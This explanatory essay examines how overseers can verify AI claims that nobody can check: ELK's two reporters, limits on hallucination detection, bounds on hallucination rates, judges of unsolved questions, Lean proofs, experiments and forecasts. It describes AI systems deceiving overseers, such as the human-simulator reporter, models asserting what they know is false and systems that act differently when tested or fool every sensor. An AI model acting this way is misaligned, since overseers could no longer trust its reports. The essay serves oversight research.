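### Two reporters that pass the same tests

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan. The system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

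The owners therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's calculations. They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" answers according to what the predictor represents, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

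| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and makes the camera show it in place | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Only the last case distinguishes the two reporters, and the owners can't label it correctly in the training data because they don't know when it has happened. If their labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces the mistakes.

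Christiano and colleagues were deliberately looking for worst cases. They claim only that nobody has ruled out the possibility that training would produce the human simulator. The two reporters reach their answers in different ways, so Christiano and colleagues also looked for kinds of training that would favour the direct translator, but they found possible failures there too. Similarly, in a real model, some of the probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained to find truth learned a character's opinion instead.

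### Why true examples are not enough

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector could learn from examples if it had unlimited data and computing power. Their setting works like this:

1. There is a numbered list of possible worlds, which may be endless. Each world is a set of statements that are true in it. One of the worlds is the real one, but the detector doesn't know which.
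2. A model can produce a certain set of statements.
3. The detector sees true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. Every true statement appears eventually. The detector can also check whether a statement is true in any given world and whether the model can produce it.
4. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model can produce anything false.
5. The detector succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

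Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists only if true statements would be enough to identify the real world, whichever world that is. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this requires each world to have a finite "fingerprint". This is a set of the world's true statements that are not all true in any smaller world on the list, meaning a world with only some of the same truths and no others. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the collection of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that follow fairly simple patterns, fails this condition.

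Suppose a model claims that the ferry from Varnes is on time on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on forever. This is true in one possible world. In each of the others, the ferry is on time up to some day *N* and late every day after that. The detector sees only examples of days when the ferry was on time.

Suppose the detector first sees day 1 over and over. The ferry might be on time only on day 1, so a successful detector must eventually guess that the model is wrong. Once it does, it sees day 2 repeatedly until it makes the same guess again, then day 3, and so on. The detector will guess "wrong" infinitely many times, even though the examples eventually include every day and so describe the world in which the model is always right. No detector can therefore succeed in all of these worlds. An on-time ferry on day 5 rules out the world where it is late from day 3, but no number of on-time days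 can rule out the world where it is always on time.

Labelled falsehoods solve this problem. In the second theorem, every statement eventually appears with a correct label, "true" or "false". The detector guesses that the model makes no errors until a statement the model can produce appears with the label "false". It will eventually find a falsehood if the model can produce one, and will never report an error otherwise. This works for any list of worlds. In the ferry example, one labelled late day is enough.

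This detector recognises only errors that somebody has already labelled. It determines whether the model ever makes an error but does not judge new claims. A clean record never proves that the model is free of errors, since the next labelled example might expose one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector would need, how much computing it would take and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong. A model that makes one error in a billion statements counts the same as one that makes errors constantly. The most serious gap for oversight is that the theorem assumes correct labels for every statement, including those that nobody can check.

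The negative result rules out a detector that is guaranteed to succeed on certain lists of claims in every world, but not one that is usually right about ordinary claims.

### Errors the model represents and errors it does not

Methods that read a model's internal activity can detect a false claim only if the model represents something that counts against it. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) imagine an ideal probe that uses everything inside a model to estimate the probability that a claim is supported. If the probe gives a false claim a low probability, the model represents some reason for doubt. If it gives the false claim a high probability, the model may not have the information needed to recognise the error. Their detector measures how widely the model's activity spreads as it processes a text, since they expect conflicting information to spread it further. They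 intend the detector only for errors that leave such a trace.

If a model learned a ferry's arrival time from a single news report that gave it as 10:30, its parameters would be the same whether the report was correct or contained a misprint, so no probe could distinguish the two cases. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, likewise argues that in the worst case no internal signal can certify that a claim is true.

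The methods in this table could expose different kinds of falsehood, but none does so reliably. The model represents a reason for doubt in the first two rows but not in the last two.

| Situation | Methods that could expose the falsehood |
|---|---|
| The model is unsure, and its answers vary | Comparing samples, asking related questions, probes |
| The model represents the truth but asserts something else | Probes trained on known truths and falsehoods, questioning, debate |
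| The model is confidently wrong, but better information exists elsewhere | A source, a second model, debate with a better-informed opponent |
| Nothing available to the overseer depends on whether the claim is true | None until somebody obtains new evidence |

A debate between two copies of a model could expose a lie, because both copies represent the truth, but it is much less likely to expose a false belief they share. An error the model repeats in every sample could belong to any of the last three rows, and comparing samples can't show which.

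### How many false claims to expect

Some errors are a predictable result of how models learn. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that nobody could work out from a rule, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Their model learns from *n* documents, each with at most one such fact and no errors, and writes text without a prompt. The model is calibrated if the probability it gives to a piece of information matches, on average, how often such information occurs in real text.

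With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, the share of the model's output that contains false claims is at least

*M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from being calibrated, *F* is the number of true facts, and *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind. The formula assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

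The first term comes from a standard statistical estimate. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in further text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model therefore assigns about a fifth of its probability to statements that were not in the sample. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most plausible statements are false.

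If *M* is 0.2, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million documents and every fact has a million plausible false alternatives, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%. For birthdays, there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the 0.0003 term becomes 0.82 and the formula gives no useful bound. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to prompts and models that can decline to answer. In its idealised setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has had only this first stage of training should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

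These results can be used to estimate how many claims will be false, but not to identify which ones. They also don't imply that such errors are inevitable. The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training data, such as capital cities, or to facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Later training can reduce errors by making the model less calibrated.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that even if a model gives up calibration, it will, with high probability, produce some false statements if it still asserts things outside its training data, however much data it has. They too assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so their proof does not cover statements the model could infer from what it has learned.

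A model can avoid these errors by abstaining when it lacks a fact. But Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only improve the score. They propose telling the model the penalty for errors in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points and abstaining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a 3-point penalty, this threshold is 75%.

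In one experiment, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but also the number of right ones. When a model abstains, the overseer learns that it is unsure but still doesn't know the correct answer, and a model that is confidently wrong will not abstain.

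### Measuring accuracy when nobody knows the answers

Every accuracy figure for an oversight method, including those from sandwiching experiments, comes from questions with known answers. Applying the figure to claims that nobody can check assumes that the method works equally well on them. Canavan and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. For example, developers might use a method that needs no labels to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. If the method was inadequate, people might not find out until something went badly wrong.

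Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most direct evidence in *UQ*. They collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Several models answered the questions, and o3, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, judged the answers. The judge ran three kinds of check, each three times, and accepted an answer only if it passed them all.

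The researchers first tested the judge on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Of the answers it accepted, 31% were right. Its accuracy was similar on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, which is some evidence that its performance carries over. The judge then accepted answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. Human reviewers checked 91 of these and found that only 10 (11%) had a right answer. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist.

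The share of accepted answers that were right could have fallen from 31% to 11% even if the judge performed just as well on the unsolved questions. On the exam, about 13% of answers were right, and the judge accepted 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on the unsolved questions, but only 4% of the answers there were right, then about 11% of the accepted answers would be right. Nobody knows the true share of right answers to the unsolved questions, so the judge may also have performed worse. Its overall accuracy of 82% on the exam would have been a poor guide, because rejecting every answer would have scored 87%.

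A stronger test is to record a method's verdicts on open questions and score them once the answers are known. But the questions that eventually get answers may be easier to judge than those that never do.

### Finding or creating a source

Sometimes a source exists but has not been found. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report finding published solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online database had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. AI screening and expert review settled 13 of them, eight of which already had solutions in the literature.

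When no source exists to check a claim against, somebody has to create one, for example by writing a proof that a computer can check, running an experiment, or waiting for a forecast to resolve.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the overseer doesn't have to follow the argument. In November 2026, Anthropic published its model Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The conjecture is roughly that some easy-to-verify polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), the 70-page paper came with a Lean version of about 73,000 lines in 324 files.

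The overseer still has to read the formal theorem and its definitions, because Lean can't determine whether they match the claim people care about. For example, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a stronger theorem than its computer-checked proof covers. The result concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

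Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests of Lean code written by AI, partly because Lean has had a bug that made it less reliable. Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He is right, but anyone can rerun the checker, and it has no incentive to persuade them.

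Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that proving software free of bugs used to take years of expert effort, but Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI system had a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems, and a computer checked every solution it found. The main limit of such proofs is that somebody must first express the claim in precise formal terms. Nobody knows how to do this for a claim such as "this AI system will not deceive its users".

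### Experiments

An experiment is informative if its result would probably be different were the claim false. Suppose the owners of the vault test the diamond, and a real diamond always passes but a fake passes a fifth of the time. If the owners think there is a 50% chance that the diamond is real, a pass raises this to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. Repeating the test adds nothing if a fake that passes once would always pass.

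The number of trials needed rises quickly when failures are rare. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which may not hold if an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently.

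Adding more sensors to the vault has a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues worry that a powerful system searching for plans that look good could find plans that fool every sensor. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run.

### Waiting for a forecast to resolve

Waiting for the outcome does little harm if the decision can be delayed. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast probability was right. If a model gives a ferry a 70% chance of being late and it is late, the right probability could still have been 60%. Across 100 independent forecasts of 70%, chance alone would typically move the share that come true by about 5 percentage points, so distinguishing a true rate of 70% from 60% takes roughly 100 forecasts.

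Some forecasts never resolve. For example, a model may predict that delays will double if the company sells a ship. Nobody can score that prediction unless the company sells one. A forecast can also change the outcome, for example if a warning about delays leads the company to hire more crew.

Models build a track record fastest on questions that resolve within weeks. Trusting a model's twenty-year forecast because of that record assumes that the model is equally good at short-term and long-term questions, and nobody can test that assumption until the twenty years have passed.
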